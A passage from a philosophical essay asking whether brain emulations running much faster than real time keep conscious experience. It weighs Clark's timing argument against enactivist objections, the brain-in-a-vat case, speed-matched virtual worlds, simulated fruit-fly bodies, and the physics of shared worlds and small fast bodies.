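Clark agrees with Block that the world isn't part of conscious experience, but he can't rule it out just because it's outside the skull. In 1998, he and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that minds sometimes extend beyond the head. Their main example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. They claimed that the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs, just as other people's brains hold theirs. So Clark needs a reason to exclude the world from conscious experience that doesn't also exclude the notebook from Otto's mind, and he argues that the body and world are too slow.

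### An orchestra and its conductor

Clark rejects some quick arguments on both sides. Something can drive a process without being part of it, though Noë sometimes writes as if it couldn't. A broadcast signal, for example, drives the picture on a television from moment to moment, but the transmitter isn't part of what physically makes up the picture. On the other side, dreams show only that some experiences can occur without an active body, not that all can. Hearing a symphony may likewise depend on the brain's hearing areas, even though some other experiences don't.

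Brain recordings don't settle the question either. Clark describes an experiment that tracked people's brain activity, moment by moment, as they looked at a picture that can be seen as either nuns or Voltaire. The picture was in front of them the whole time, so an enactivist could say that it and their eye movements were part of the experience, and the recordings couldn't prove otherwise.

The best enactivist argument, as Clark reconstructs it, starts from the idea that brain, body and surroundings may affect one another so continuously that nobody can separate out the brain's contribution. For example, active brain cells need more blood, and the blood supply in turn affects what the cells do, which is why standing up too fast can make a person dizzy.

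Entanglement alone doesn't answer Block, because the body might still matter only through its effects on the brain. So the argument has a further premise, that some experiences require brain activity to unfold in a distinctive way over time, which in nature it can't do without the right body and surroundings. Clark compares this to an orchestra that can't play the same way without its conductor. Noë says that if rolling a wine across the tongue is the only biologically possible way to produce its flavour, then the wine, the tongue and the rolling are all part of the experience's physical basis.

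Emulation is a problem for this argument at any speed because it removes the biological limit. An emulated brain that started in the right state could go through the same sequence from a recording of a sip, without wine or a tongue. An enactivist could reply that the sequence isn't enough for the experience, but that is a stronger claim than the original argument, which relies on the sequence being impossible without the wine.

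### Why Clark thinks the body is too slow

Clark thinks the argument so far ends in stalemate for human beings. The world drives the brain, and the brain may need to be driven in just that way, but this doesn't settle whether the world is part of the experience. Clark tries to break the stalemate with Chalmers's 2008 suggestion that consciousness needs direct access to information at very high bandwidth, meaning a large amount of information per second.

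Clark develops this into an argument about timing. On some theories, conscious experience depends on separate groups of brain cells firing within a thousandth of a second of each other. This might be how the brain combines information from different areas, such as the colour and shape of a cup. Or synchronised firing might accompany attention, which lets information into working memory and so into consciousness.

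Clark argues that the body can't take part in anything that precise, a point he takes from the neuroscientist and philosopher Chris Eliasmith. Bodies have mass, so they are slow to move. This makes the body a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through but weakens or blocks fast ones. A wall filters sound in the same way, which is why people next door hear a stereo's bass better than its treble. Signals between brain areas are not slowed by the body's mass.

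If these theories are right, the fast coordination that produces an experience happens entirely within the nervous system. Muscles and surroundings can start and steer this coordination, but they move too slowly to be part of it. Clark concludes that they are causes of experience but not parts of it, and that this follows from how the body works, not from a prejudice in favour of the brain.

The argument doesn't apply to Otto's notebook, because a belief that sits unused for weeks doesn't need millisecond timing. Clark also allows that hand gestures, though slow, can be part of a person's reasoning, but the person's conscious experience at the time would still depend only on the brain.

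Clark presents the conclusion as probable, and it depends on theories of synchronised firing that may be wrong. A footnote limits it to "standard human agents circa 2009", since a fast enough link between brain and machine might one day extend the physical basis of experience. An emulation would be a clear exception, because signals leave its brain as data, without passing through muscle, and another device could exchange data with it as fast as its own parts do with each other. By Clark's reasoning, the boundary of its experience would lie wherever the signals slow down.

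### Light is fast and arms are slow

Thompson and Cosmelli raise three objections to this argument. One is that the body hardly slows incoming signals. Light passes through the lens of the eye in a tiny fraction of the time the brain takes to respond to it.

This is true, and it exposes a gap in Clark's argument. Eliasmith was describing signals going from the brain to the world, while Clark applies the filter to signals coming in. But enactivists describe perception as involving both directions. Fingers have to close on a sponge before there is any pressure to feel, and one slow stage is enough to keep millisecond coordination from travelling around the whole loop. So the filter still counts against loops that include movement, but not against the view that the light reaching the eye is part of seeing.

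Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, asks why the parts of an experience should have to run at similar speeds. The spring, gears and wheels of a wristwatch move differently, but the watch keeps time because each does its job at the right moment. Vold also argues that speed can't distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones. An experienced driver makes rapid adjustments without being aware of them, so unconscious processing may need fast signals too. If the world is too slow to be part of conscious experience, it may also be too slow to be part of many unconscious processes.

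That second point does little to weaken Clark's position, since he can still claim that standing beliefs extend beyond the brain. The wristwatch is a better objection, but it helps less when the mind is accelerated. At human speed, the fingers are slower than the brain but act at the right moment, because the brain developed along with them. At k = 1,000 they would act far too late, just as a watch would not keep time if one wheel turned at a thousandth of its proper speed.

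### Experience as a relationship

Thompson and Cosmelli also object that Clark assumes an experience is something inside a person, and then looks for the machinery that produces it. They regard perceiving as a relationship between an organism and its surroundings. Fast brain processes are necessary for that relationship, but so are other things. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. The stomach might go through the same internal states as before, but it wouldn't be digesting anything.

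Dave Ward made a similar complaint in 2012. He thinks Clark misreads enactivists as hypothesizing that the machinery of experience happens to include some of the environment. In Ward's view, enactivists start from an account of what it is for a person to perceive something, and only then ask what this implies about the machinery.

Clark's timing argument therefore can't refute someone who already holds that experience is a relationship, but the comparison with digestion gives others little reason to adopt that view. Digestion happens to food, so an empty stomach isn't digesting. Seeing a cup may be similar, since nobody can see a cup that isn't there. But a dreamer can have the experience of seeming to see a cup, and estimating an accelerated mind's welfare requires knowing whether it has experiences, even if some of them don't count as seeing.

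Thompson and Cosmelli's remaining objection is that Clark explains only why people have one experience rather than another, and not the harder problem of why they are conscious at all. What a person sees can change several times a second, but being awake is a background condition that changes slowly, and a slow body could well be part of it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz pointed out that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that the studies behind this claim test people who are already awake and able to report what they see, so the studies can't show what being conscious requires.

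They are right that Clark ignores this. But their evidence is that wakefulness depends on deep brain structures that also regulate the body, and Block could again reply that the rest of the body is only a cause of experience. They answer that brain and body are too entangled for anyone to explain consciousness by the brain alone, but they accept that brain states could still fix what an experience is like. Their dispute with Block on this point is therefore largely about how to explain consciousness, and it gives no separate reason to expect an emulated brain to lose its experiences when k rises.

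Speed could still matter if the background condition required a living body, because a living body could not keep up with the accelerated mind. At a speedup of k = 1,000, an emulated person's 16-hour waking day takes 58 seconds of clock time.

### Where does the list of parts end?

Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein have tried to rescue the entanglement argument with predictive processing, the theory of the predicting brain that Clark used to explain dreams. *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, a critique of their work, describes their argument against Clark. Organisms keep prediction errors low by acting as well as by revising their predictions, so the predicting system can include more than a brain. They describe the system's boundary as a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary through which a system and its surroundings influence each other. They think this boundary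 can shift to include something outside the body, as when a spider comes to rely on its web.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein also think that the parts of an experience can be spread over time. They discuss a woman called Eva who felt estranged after moving from Poland to Canada. In their view, the Polish customs she had grown up with were part of that feeling, along with what was happening in her brain in Canada. This suggests a reply to Clark, because if an experience has parts that are years old, events lasting a millisecond can't be the whole of it.

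The critique answers that Eva's past may simply have shaped her brain. A weightlifter needs barbells to build and keep strength, but the strength is in the body. The critique also attacks a test that the entanglement argument relies on, devised by the philosopher Susan Hurley. In a simplified version, two physically identical people stand in identical white rooms, each with a black ball on the right. Someone moves one person's ball to the left and gives that person lenses that swap left and right. As long as both people only look, their brains and experiences can stay the same. When both reach to the right, one touches a ball and the other touches nothing, so their brain activity diverges. Hurley concludes that nobody can duplicate an active person's experience without also duplicating the relevant surroundings, and that the surroundings are therefore part of the experience.

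By the same test, the air in the room would also be part of the experience. If one room had no oxygen, the person in it would choke instead of playing with the ball. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein don't want to count oxygen, and suggest counting only things that help an organism keep its prediction errors low over time. But according to the critique, a sweater in winter also does that, by keeping the body near the temperature the brain expects.

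Hurley's test can't settle the question with differences in speed either. Suppose two identical emulations at k = 1,000 each reach for a ball, one with an ordinary arm in an ordinary room and the other in a matched world. The one in the matched world touches its ball after one internal second, and the other after about 17 internal minutes. Their brain activity will differ, and presumably their experiences will too. Block would also expect these differences, because the two brains receive different signals. So the test shows that the pace of the world affects experience, which both sides accept, but can't show that the world is part of experience.

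### Directness instead of speed

Chalmers no longer thinks that bandwidth explains why experience stays inside the head. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, he accepts Vold's point that vision carries an enormous amount of information, most of which is lost at the eye and on the way to the brain. He now proposes that consciousness requires information to be directly available for controlling what a person does, says and thinks. Information about a cup has to travel from the cup to the eye, then to the visual areas of the brain, and then to the systems that control action, speech and thought. Information in the brain activity behind an experience has to travel only part of that last stage.

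Vold had already objected that eyes have no more direct access to the world than a pair of glasses does. Chalmers replies that this is the wrong comparison, because the brain's control systems can use information already in the brain without perceiving it, but have to perceive a cup.

On this proposal, experience can extend to what a mind is wired to, even outside the head, but not to what it perceives. Vold imagines doctors replacing a patient's failing brain cells with an "iCog", a device worn on the ear like a hearing aid and connected to the brain by a thin wire. The device could even be made of living neurons, in which case it could hardly be too slow. Chalmers agrees that experience could extend into a circuit of this kind, but not into a notebook or a cup. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since an opponent can deny that consciousness needs such direct availability.

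Directness gives more sensible results for emulations than speed does. An emulation has no skull, and at k = 1,000 its processors might be spread over a large building. Chalmers's boundary would include all the processors and exclude a cup seen through a camera, whatever the value of k.

Clark's boundary could move when k changes. An emulation might run at a thousandth of human speed and control an ordinary robot arm. An event that takes a millisecond in a human brain would take a second in this emulation, about as long as the arm needs to reach for a cup. If only slowness kept the arm out of the emulation's experience, running the emulation on slower hardware could make the arm part of that experience. Clark might accept this, since the footnote about future technology already allows the boundary to move. But it is odd for a mind to gain a part merely by slowing down, which suggests that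 speed was a proxy for something else, perhaps directness.

### What raising k does to the gap

A simple model shows how quickly acceleration widens the gap between brain and body. Suppose a limb behaves like the most basic kind of low-pass filter and takes about a tenth of a second to respond, a figure chosen for illustration. The emulated brain tells it to swing back and forth f times per internal second, which is kf times per clock second. With τ as the response time, the limb swings through this fraction of the distance commanded:

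1 / √(1 + (2πkfτ)²)

| Commanded swings per internal second | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000 with a body 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in squeezing a sponge | 85% | 16% | 0.16% | 85% |
| 40, like some fast brain rhythms | 4% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 4% |

At human speed, the body is too slow to follow the brain's fast rhythms, but it can follow the signals for ordinary movements. At k = 1,000, it is too slow for those signals too. The emulation can still squeeze a sponge, but only by commanding a movement that is extremely slow by its own clock. Speeding up the body by the same factor divides τ by k, which cancels the k in the formula and restores the original percentages.

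On Clark's view, the widening gap doesn't threaten the accelerated mind's experience, because the body isn't part of that experience. Speeding up the brain's processes alone could be enough for fast experience. This goes beyond Clark's argument, which concerns living human brains, and it depends on what the millisecond timing is for. If cells must fire together so that the brain can combine their signals, their timing only has to be close relative to the brain's other processes. At k = 1,000, a millisecond becomes a microsecond, and the signals still combine. But if experience needs real milliseconds, acceleration threatens it however fast the surroundings run.

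Even if Clark is right, a slow world could still change experience a great deal. Clark accepts that some experiences may have their exact character only when the body and surroundings drive the brain in a particular way. At k = 1,000, a one-second sip of wine lasts about 17 internal minutes, and the brain activity it produces is unlikely to match the activity that normally underlies the flavour. The emulation could therefore lose that flavour even if the wine is only a cause of the experience and not part of it.

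Enactivists are in a more awkward position, because to resist Clark they have to say that a slow body can be part of an experience that also involves very fast brain processes. At human speed, reaching for a cup already takes about a thousand times as long as the millisecond coordination in Clark's argument. At k = 1,000, it takes a million times as long. Enactivists who accept the first ratio can't reject the second merely because the body is slower than the brain. They need a reason to think that the loop fails at some ratio between the two.

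The experiments on delay suggest one possible reason. People felt less in control of a virtual hand when it lagged too far behind, so an action and its result may have to occur close together, in the mind's own time, to belong to a single experience. An ordinary reach would be too slow even at a fairly low k. If the body were sped up along with the mind, the results of moving a hand or turning a camera could come soon enough, but the emulation would still have to wait for a cup to fall or a person to answer.

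## Does a virtual world running at the mind's speed restore the loop?

In a matched world, a virtual cup takes 0.45 internal seconds to fall one metre, however fast the mind runs. An emulation at k = 1,000 could catch the cup and hear somebody laugh at the pace its original was used to. This removes the mismatch between mind and world, provided the programmer speeds up the whole loop, but it doesn't settle whether enactivists should count dealings with virtual things as dealings with a world.

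### Everything that has to speed up

The emulated brain needs a simulated body, with muscles that take time to build up force and limbs that take time to swing. It also needs senses, objects and other people. Each of these has to take as long in internal time as it would for an ordinary person in clock time. At k = 1,000, that leaves very little clock time for any of them:

| Part of the loop | Internal time | Clock time at k = 1,000 |
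|---|---|---|
| Eye movement | 50 milliseconds | 50 microseconds |
| Delay before seeing one's own hand move | 100 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Short pause before someone answers | 200 milliseconds | 200 microseconds |
| Cup falling one metre | 0.45 seconds | 0.45 milliseconds |
| Heartbeat | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| Night's sleep | 8 hours | 29 seconds |

A simulation advances in small steps of simulated time, so computing the steps faster speeds up everything in it, and the programmer doesn't have to adjust these one at a time. Measured by an outside clock, gravity in the virtual room is then k² times its normal strength, or a million times at k = 1,000. Raising gravity alone would make the cup fall fast enough for the accelerated mind, but the arm reaching for it would still move too slowly.

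The programmer has to keep the body's usual delays but shrink them by a factor of k. A human brain is used to seeing its hand move a moment after it sends the command. If the virtual body responded instantly, the emulation might at first feel its hand move before it had sent the command, a reversal like the one that Stetson and colleagues produced with key presses and flashes.

Other people have to run at the same speed too. They could be other emulations or simulated characters, but an ordinary person who joined through a headset would speak far too slowly. An emulation at k = 1,000 couldn't hold a normal conversation with one at k = 100 either, unless one of them changed speed.

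A virtual world can also be paused, unlike the physical world. If a crowded scene takes the computer too long to work out, the programmer can pause the brain model until the scene is ready. This lowers the mind's average speed, but the emulation has no memory of the pause, and mind and world stay matched.

Multiplying every rate in a loop by the same factor leaves its path unchanged, so an emulation at k = 1,000 in a virtual world sped up to match goes through the same states as it would if both ran at k = 1. Unless experience depends on absolute timing, anyone who attributes experience to the slower emulation should also attribute it to the faster one. The question for an enactivist is therefore whether a virtual world running at human speed is good enough to support experience.

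### What a vat would need

Philosophers have for decades imagined a similar case, in which surgeons move a brain from its body to a vat, where a supercomputer stimulates its nerves exactly as the body used to. Many assume that the brain would have the same experiences as before. In *Brain in a vat or body in a world*, Thompson and Cosmelli ask what it would take to build such a vat, and they describe the physiology in more detail in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010).

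The vat must first keep the brain alive. It needs fluid to cushion the brain and carry away waste, and a pump and a blood supply that sends more to whichever regions are active. The supply of sugar, for example, has to follow demand closely. Active brain cells prompt neighbouring cells to take sugar from the blood. When the brain needs more, it triggers the release of cortisol and adrenaline, while the pancreas releases less insulin, and muscle and fat take up less sugar. The brain's needs change with what it is doing, so the vat has to respond to the brain directly and can't wait for a technician to assess them.

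The brain also generates most of its own activity. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate that responding to the environment takes no more than 1% of the brain's energy budget. A computer can't control the brain just by choosing its inputs, because an input's effect can depend on what the brain is already doing, and most inputs result from the brain's own earlier activity. They also draw on Antonio Damasio's theory that a basic sense of self arises from the nervous system's constant monitoring of the body. The vat would therefore have to give the brain something to monitor and regulate.

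Finally, the brain needs sensory feedback. An artificial eye would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move the eyes. It would also have to avoid upsetting the brain's chemistry, since every stimulation changes what the brain needs. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain must control these devices itself.

By this point the vat has become a surrogate body, a system that does for the brain what a body does. Thompson and Cosmelli define such a system by its organisation rather than its materials. It must sustain itself and control its own sensory and motor interactions with the outside world. They write in the 2010 chapter that if the vat let the brain keep up its normal regulation, there would be reason to believe that some kind of subjectivity was present. That subjectivity would belong to the brain and vat together.

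### Practical and principled reasons

Thompson and Cosmelli write that the brain needs "real (synthetic, not virtual)" sensorimotor systems. Read literally, this rules out a virtual body at any speed, but the reasons they give are mostly practical.

They borrow one reason from Daniel Dennett, who argued that even the fastest computer couldn't work out the right stimulation in time, and that there are too many possibilities to store in advance. If a mind chose between just two movements ten times a second, one minute could go about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ different ways, too many for any library of recordings. An interactive simulation doesn't need such a library, because it computes only the minute that happens.

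Computing the feedback in time is a more serious problem for a living brain than for an emulated one, because a living brain doesn't slow down to match a slow computer. If the feedback takes a thousand times longer to compute than it should, the programmer can run the emulated brain a thousand times slower too. So for an emulation, slow computation limits how large k can be, but it doesn't prevent the loop from existing.

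The biological evidence in *Embodiment or Envatment?* shows that a crude virtual body would not be enough. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, the muscles used in feeding respond slowly, and their response depends on their recent activity. Researchers who modelled these muscles concluded that they and their chemistry help control the movement, and that their computing capability rivals that of the nervous system. A programmer who replaced them with simple hinges would leave out part of what the brain relies on.

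Another of the chapter's examples supports the case for virtual bodies. As ferrets grow up, their auditory cortex changes how it represents the location of sounds. To find out why, experimenters played young ferrets sounds as an adult's ears would receive them. The results suggested that the change came entirely from the growth of the ears and other structures outside the nervous system. Cosmelli and Thompson use this to show how much the body matters. But the adult ears in the experiment were virtual, and the young ferrets' brains could use them.

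Matching the virtual world's speed to the mind's still leaves a principled objection, that whatever has experiences must be alive. Cosmelli and Thompson say that the brain and vat together must regulate a flow of matter and energy to keep themselves going. A virtual body regulates only simulated energy. If its simulated blood sugar runs out, the emulation might feel faint, but the computer goes on drawing electricity as before, and a programmer could hold the sugar level at a healthy value.

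Someone who sides with Block could reply that if a surrogate body is anything that keeps a brain working and gives it the right feedback, then a good virtual body qualifies, and Block can agree that the brain needs one as a cause of its experiences. They could add that if the claim is instead that the surrogate must be a living thing in the physical world, the facts about pumps and optic nerves don't establish it, because they show only that a living brain is very hard to support in any other way.

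Thompson and Cosmelli do have a further reason, which is that they think consciousness is itself part of how an organism regulates its life. They present this as a hypothesis about biological consciousness, and they have little interest in what is merely conceivable. Their argument from the entanglement of brain and body is much weaker for an emulation, because a programmer could freeze a simulated hormone and let the simulated neurons carry on. They also leave open whether a brain could have some form of consciousness with bodily signals that only roughly match the normal ones. Their argument therefore gives enactivists good reason to demand a rich, responsive virtual body, but only those who already think experience requires life have reason to reject one.

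### Virtual cups and sponges

Sensorimotor theorists don't require a perceiver to be alive, so a matched world should suit them better. They do require the perceiver to have something to interact with. Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real. On his view, a virtual cup is a digital object made of data and processes in a computer. It exists and affects other things, though it isn't an ordinary cup.

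When an emulation squeezes a virtual sponge, one physical process in the computer affects another, which affects the first in return. This mutual influence is enough for coupling. A film played at the mind's speed wouldn't be coupled to the emulation, because the emulation's actions wouldn't affect it.

There is some evidence that this kind of control matters. In an experiment by Held and Hein, which Barandiaran uses to defend enactivism, pairs of kittens grew up seeing much the same things, but only one of each pair could control its movement. The other was attached to it and carried along. When the experimenters later put the passive kitten in front of a drop covered with glass, it walked straight across without seeming to notice. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that it hadn't had enough practice walking near edges. Barandiaran replies that the active kitten had no practice with edges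 either, but admits that some of these experiments may show poor coordination rather than poor perception, and that what perception needs in order to develop may differ from what it needs afterwards. An emulation copied from an adult has already developed, so the kittens are more relevant to a mind that grows up in a virtual world.

A matched world also restores access to the hidden sides of things. Leaning over to see the back of a tomato again takes one internal second instead of 17 internal minutes, so the back is as available to the accelerated mind as it is to us. Noë calls our sense of what is out of view "virtual presence", a term unrelated to computers.

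The programmer might not compute the back of the tomato until the emulation leans over to look. If presence is only a matter of access, this seems acceptable as long as the back always appears in time and looks the same on every visit. Barandiaran thinks Noë is wrong to locate virtual presence outside the head. He argues that some detail is always out of view, however long we explore something, so our sense of that detail must have a basis in the brain. On his account, too, leaving the back uncomputed would be no obstacle, since the emulation's sense of it would come from its own brain model.

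People using virtual reality don't seem to need a virtual body that closely copies a human one. Wright, Petit and Schnack (2026), in *Functional Sufficiency in VR*, draw on earlier studies in which people moved through virtual places by different methods. Behaviour and emotional responses stayed stable as long as people could sense, recognise and inspect things and get feedback. They propose defining embodiment by an intact loop between perception and action rather than by anatomical likeness. But everyone in such studies also has a living body, so we can't infer from the results whether a virtual body would be enough on its own.

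### Is it the same person?

Enactivism is one of several theories on which the mind depends on the body. Some people think these theories all rule out mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, agrees that embodiment and uploading are incompatible, but thinks people usually give the wrong reason. On his account, the main conflict is over identity, and whether a computer could be conscious is secondary. Uploading assumes that a mind is a pattern that can move from one physical system to another and remain the same individual, while theories of embodiment imply that a mind's identity depends on the details of its physical parts.

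If Cappuccio is right, an emulation might have experiences without being the person who was scanned. Neither its speed nor its surroundings would change that. This matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to be uploaded, but the emulation could be happy or miserable whether or not it is that person.

Clowes and Gärtner, in a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem* (Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito, 2021), are more hopeful about survival. They respond to Corabi and Schneider, who argue that people can't survive a sudden upload because ordinary objects don't jump from one place and material to another. Clowes and Gärtner point out that people already rely on phones to remember and plan. If Otto's notebook can be part of his mind, a phone can be part of its owner's mind, and part of the owner is already digital. Uploading could then happen gradually, over years or decades.

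They also suggest that part of who we are lies in skills we exercise with particular tools, such as playing the violin. On that view, a matched world could help preserve a person. At k = 1,000, a violinist with an ordinary robot body would wait many internal minutes for each stroke of the bow, and could hardly go on being a violinist. The skill would still work with a good virtual violin in a matched world.

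### Flies in simulated bodies

Nobody has placed an emulated human in a virtual body, but several groups have done something similar with fruit flies. There are two detailed simulated fly bodies. NeuroMechFly, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom in its joints. The other has 67 segments and 102 degrees of freedom, and it also simulates sticky feet and the flow of air around the wings. The original controllers for these bodies were fairly simple compared with the best brain models. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead builds the wiring diagram of a fly's brain into the structure of the controller.

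In March 2026, a company called Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, but only a few of its outputs affect the body. The engineers set the strength of each output's effect by hand, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The model processed visual input, but this had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

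Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, went further by including the nerve cord, roughly the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and leaving the entire link between brain and body untrained. On average, their fly reached about 30 of the 32 odour sources spread across nine walled arenas. When they randomly rewired the network, the fly reached about six.

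They also cut the loop by recording the commands sent to the legs during a successful run and playing them back to flies that started out facing 30 degrees to one side, ignoring their networks' responses. These flies reached 2% of the sources in each arena, compared with 94% for flies that started at the same angle with the loop intact. Movements that succeed with live feedback can be useless without it, in a virtual world as in a physical one.

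The brain model's share of the navigating is less clear. Minnick and colleagues wrote a rule that turned the fly towards the stronger odour by slowing the legs on that side, and they acknowledge that this rule computes the turn. The network supplied a number that set how strongly to turn, and whether towards the odour or away. *The cyborg fly* rebuilt the system and found that with the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed, a scrambled network did about as well as the real one. So the loop worked, but the engineers' rule did much to close it.

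| Work | Neurons in the model | Brain and body exchange signals every | Main engineered parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | About 140,000 | 15 milliseconds | Hand-chosen links to the body, trained leg controllers |
| Minnick and colleagues | 172,433 | 50 milliseconds | Odour-turning rule, built-in walking rhythm |
| *The cyborg fly* | 155,858 (female) and 166,700 (male) | 0.1 milliseconds for muscles, 1 millisecond for senses | Walking controller, trained flight controller |

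The table gives intervals in simulated time, so they stay in the same proportion to the fly's movements however fast the computer runs.

*The cyborg fly* also shows why matching the brain's clock to the body's isn't enough. The fly's wiring produced a reflex that resisted pushes on a leg joint, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. Walking speed depended much more on the hardware. The fly walked at 11 to 14 millimetres per second with a fast idealised motor, but at only about 5 with a more realistic pair of muscles, even though its brain and body ran on the same clock.

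Flying was harder still. Without a trained controller, the free-flying fly tipped over within about a quarter of a second, possibly because the simulated body damped its own rotation too quickly. It halved the rotation in about half a wingbeat, while a real fly takes about two wingbeats. Stability might instead depend on features of the nervous system that a wiring diagram leaves out. Still, an emulation could struggle to balance in a virtual body sped up by exactly the right factor if the body's parts respond at the wrong speeds relative to one another.

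These flies' bodies fall well short of a surrogate body in Thompson and Cosmelli's sense. They have no metabolism to maintain, and the flies' nervous systems don't regulate their bodies' chemistry. Eon Systems says that its model largely lacks hormonal changes, learning and internal states such as hunger. Minnick and colleagues added a simple form of learning, and their fly learned to turn away from an odour it had previously approached. This is a small example of interaction with a virtual world causing a lasting change in a nervous system.

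None of this gives a value for k. The runs in *The cyborg fly* took about 1,700 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour), but that total covers many kinds of run and doesn't show how long each simulated second took to compute. The simulation's step sizes do show how demanding acceleration would be. The network advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the body needed steps ten times shorter because longer ones produced false movements. At k = 1,000, a computer would have to finish each step of the body's physics in 10 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel three metres.

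A simulated fly would also be convenient for testing what happens when only the mind speeds up. In the system built by Minnick and colleagues, the network and the body take turns running for 50 milliseconds of simulated time. Running the network for 500 milliseconds per turn, while leaving the body at 50, would give a fly at k = 10 in an ordinary world. If the fly found less food, researchers could speed up the body and the odours to match and see whether its performance recovered.

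### How large can a shared world be?

If two emulations share a matched world, signals have to travel between the computers that run them, and nothing can speed those signals up beyond the speed of light. Suppose that for an exchange to feel immediate, a reply must arrive within an ordinary reaction time of about 0.1 internal seconds. At speed factor k, that is 0.1/k clock seconds. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

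distance = (speed of light × 0.1 seconds) / 2k

At k = 1,000, the reaction takes 0.1 milliseconds, and light can reach a point 15 kilometres away and return in that time.

| Speed factor | Greatest distance for an immediate reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 15 kilometres |
| 10,000 | 1.5 kilometres |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres |

The real distances would be shorter, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and the computers take time to produce a reply. At human speed, people on different continents can share a virtual room fairly comfortably. At k = 1,000, the room's inhabitants would all have to run on computers in the same city, and at k = 1,000,000, in the same building. Hanson expects emulated people to gather in dense cities partly to avoid such delays.

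Beyond these distances, contact gradually gets worse. Two emulations at k = 1,000 whose computers were 100 kilometres apart would wait at least two-thirds of an internal second for each other's replies, as on a bad satellite call. Between London and New York, the wait would be at least 37 internal seconds. They could exchange messages, but they couldn't carry a virtual sofa down a staircase together, because each would feel the other's pull too late. A programmer could hide some of the delay by predicting each one's next move, as online games often do, but each emulation would then be responding partly to a guess.

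This matters to enactivists who regard interaction with other people as a basic part of mental life. An emulation at k = 1,000,000 could have a perfectly responsive virtual body and pick up any object in its room, but it would have immediate contact only with people whose computers were within 15 metres and would have to exchange delayed messages with everyone else.

The physical world would be even further away. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has argued that intelligence depends on rich sensory and motor contact with the outside world, so an artificial mind couldn't become superhuman in isolation. He was writing about intelligence, not experience, and a matched world with many inhabitants is much less isolated than a vat. Its inhabitants can surprise and teach one another, and bring in whole libraries as data. But they can't learn from a virtual laboratory how a new material will behave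 if nobody has put the relevant physics into the simulation. Otherwise, somebody has to make and test the material, and an accelerated mind can do that only with a physical body or the help of someone who has one.

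## Can a smaller and faster physical body keep pace?

An accelerated mind that wants to act in the physical world needs a body that can keep up, and a full-sized body can't. A hand reaching for a cup moves at about one metre per second. At k = 1,000, the hand would have to move at a kilometre per second, faster than most rifle bullets, for the reach to take the usual internal time. Its motors would have to be a million times as strong.

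Hanson suggests shrinking the body instead. An emulation running k times faster would find it natural to control a body k times smaller. Bostrom similarly suggests that a fast mind could act through tiny manipulators. At k = 1,000, an exact scale copy of a person 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kilograms would be 1.7 millimetres tall and weigh 70 micrograms, about as much as a drop of drizzle. The emulation's processors presumably wouldn't fit inside, but they could control the body by radio from up to 15 kilometres away without a noticeable delay.

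### Why small limbs are quick

The physiologist A. V. Hill worked out in 1950 how the speed of a limb should depend on its size, and Marsh (1988), in *Ontogenesis of Contractile Properties of Skeletal Muscle and Sprint Performance*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose an animal shrinks without changing shape, and let L be its length. A muscle's force depends on its cross-section, so it falls as L². The mass of the limb falls as L³, and the distance the limb has to move falls as L. The time to move from rest under a steady force is then

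t = √(2 × distance × mass / force) ∝ √(L × L³ / L²) = L

A limb a thousandth as long completes the same movement in a thousandth of the time, because the hand still travels at one metre per second but has only a thousandth of the distance to cover.

Movements driven by gravity speed up much less as a body shrinks. In *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020) derive Hill's result for a leg swung by muscle. They also show that the time to fall and the period of a pendulum shrink only with the square root of length, so reducing a body's length a thousandfold shortens these times by a factor of about 32.

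They then replaced the ideal shapes with measured proportions of mammals, and simulated animals from one gram to ten tonnes. The time to swing a leg increased with body size slightly less steeply than Hill's rule predicts. If that trend continued down to 70 micrograms, far below the mass of the smallest mammal, a thousandfold reduction in length would make the swing about 330 times faster.

### Muscle can't shorten fast enough

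These simulations let muscles pull with full force however fast they shorten, which real muscles can't do. For a small limb to swing through the same angle in a thousandth of the time, its muscles must shorten a thousand times as fast relative to their length. Hill assumed that evolution would give small animals muscles fast enough for this.

Marsh tested the assumption on a species of desert lizard that hatches at about 4 grams and must fend for itself immediately. By Hill's rule, a lizard growing from 4 to 60 grams should take about 59% fewer strides per second when sprinting. Stride rate actually fell by between 40 and 48%, while the top speed of a leg muscle, measured in muscle lengths per second, fell by only about 20%. The small lizards stepped faster than the large ones, but their muscles were not proportionally faster.

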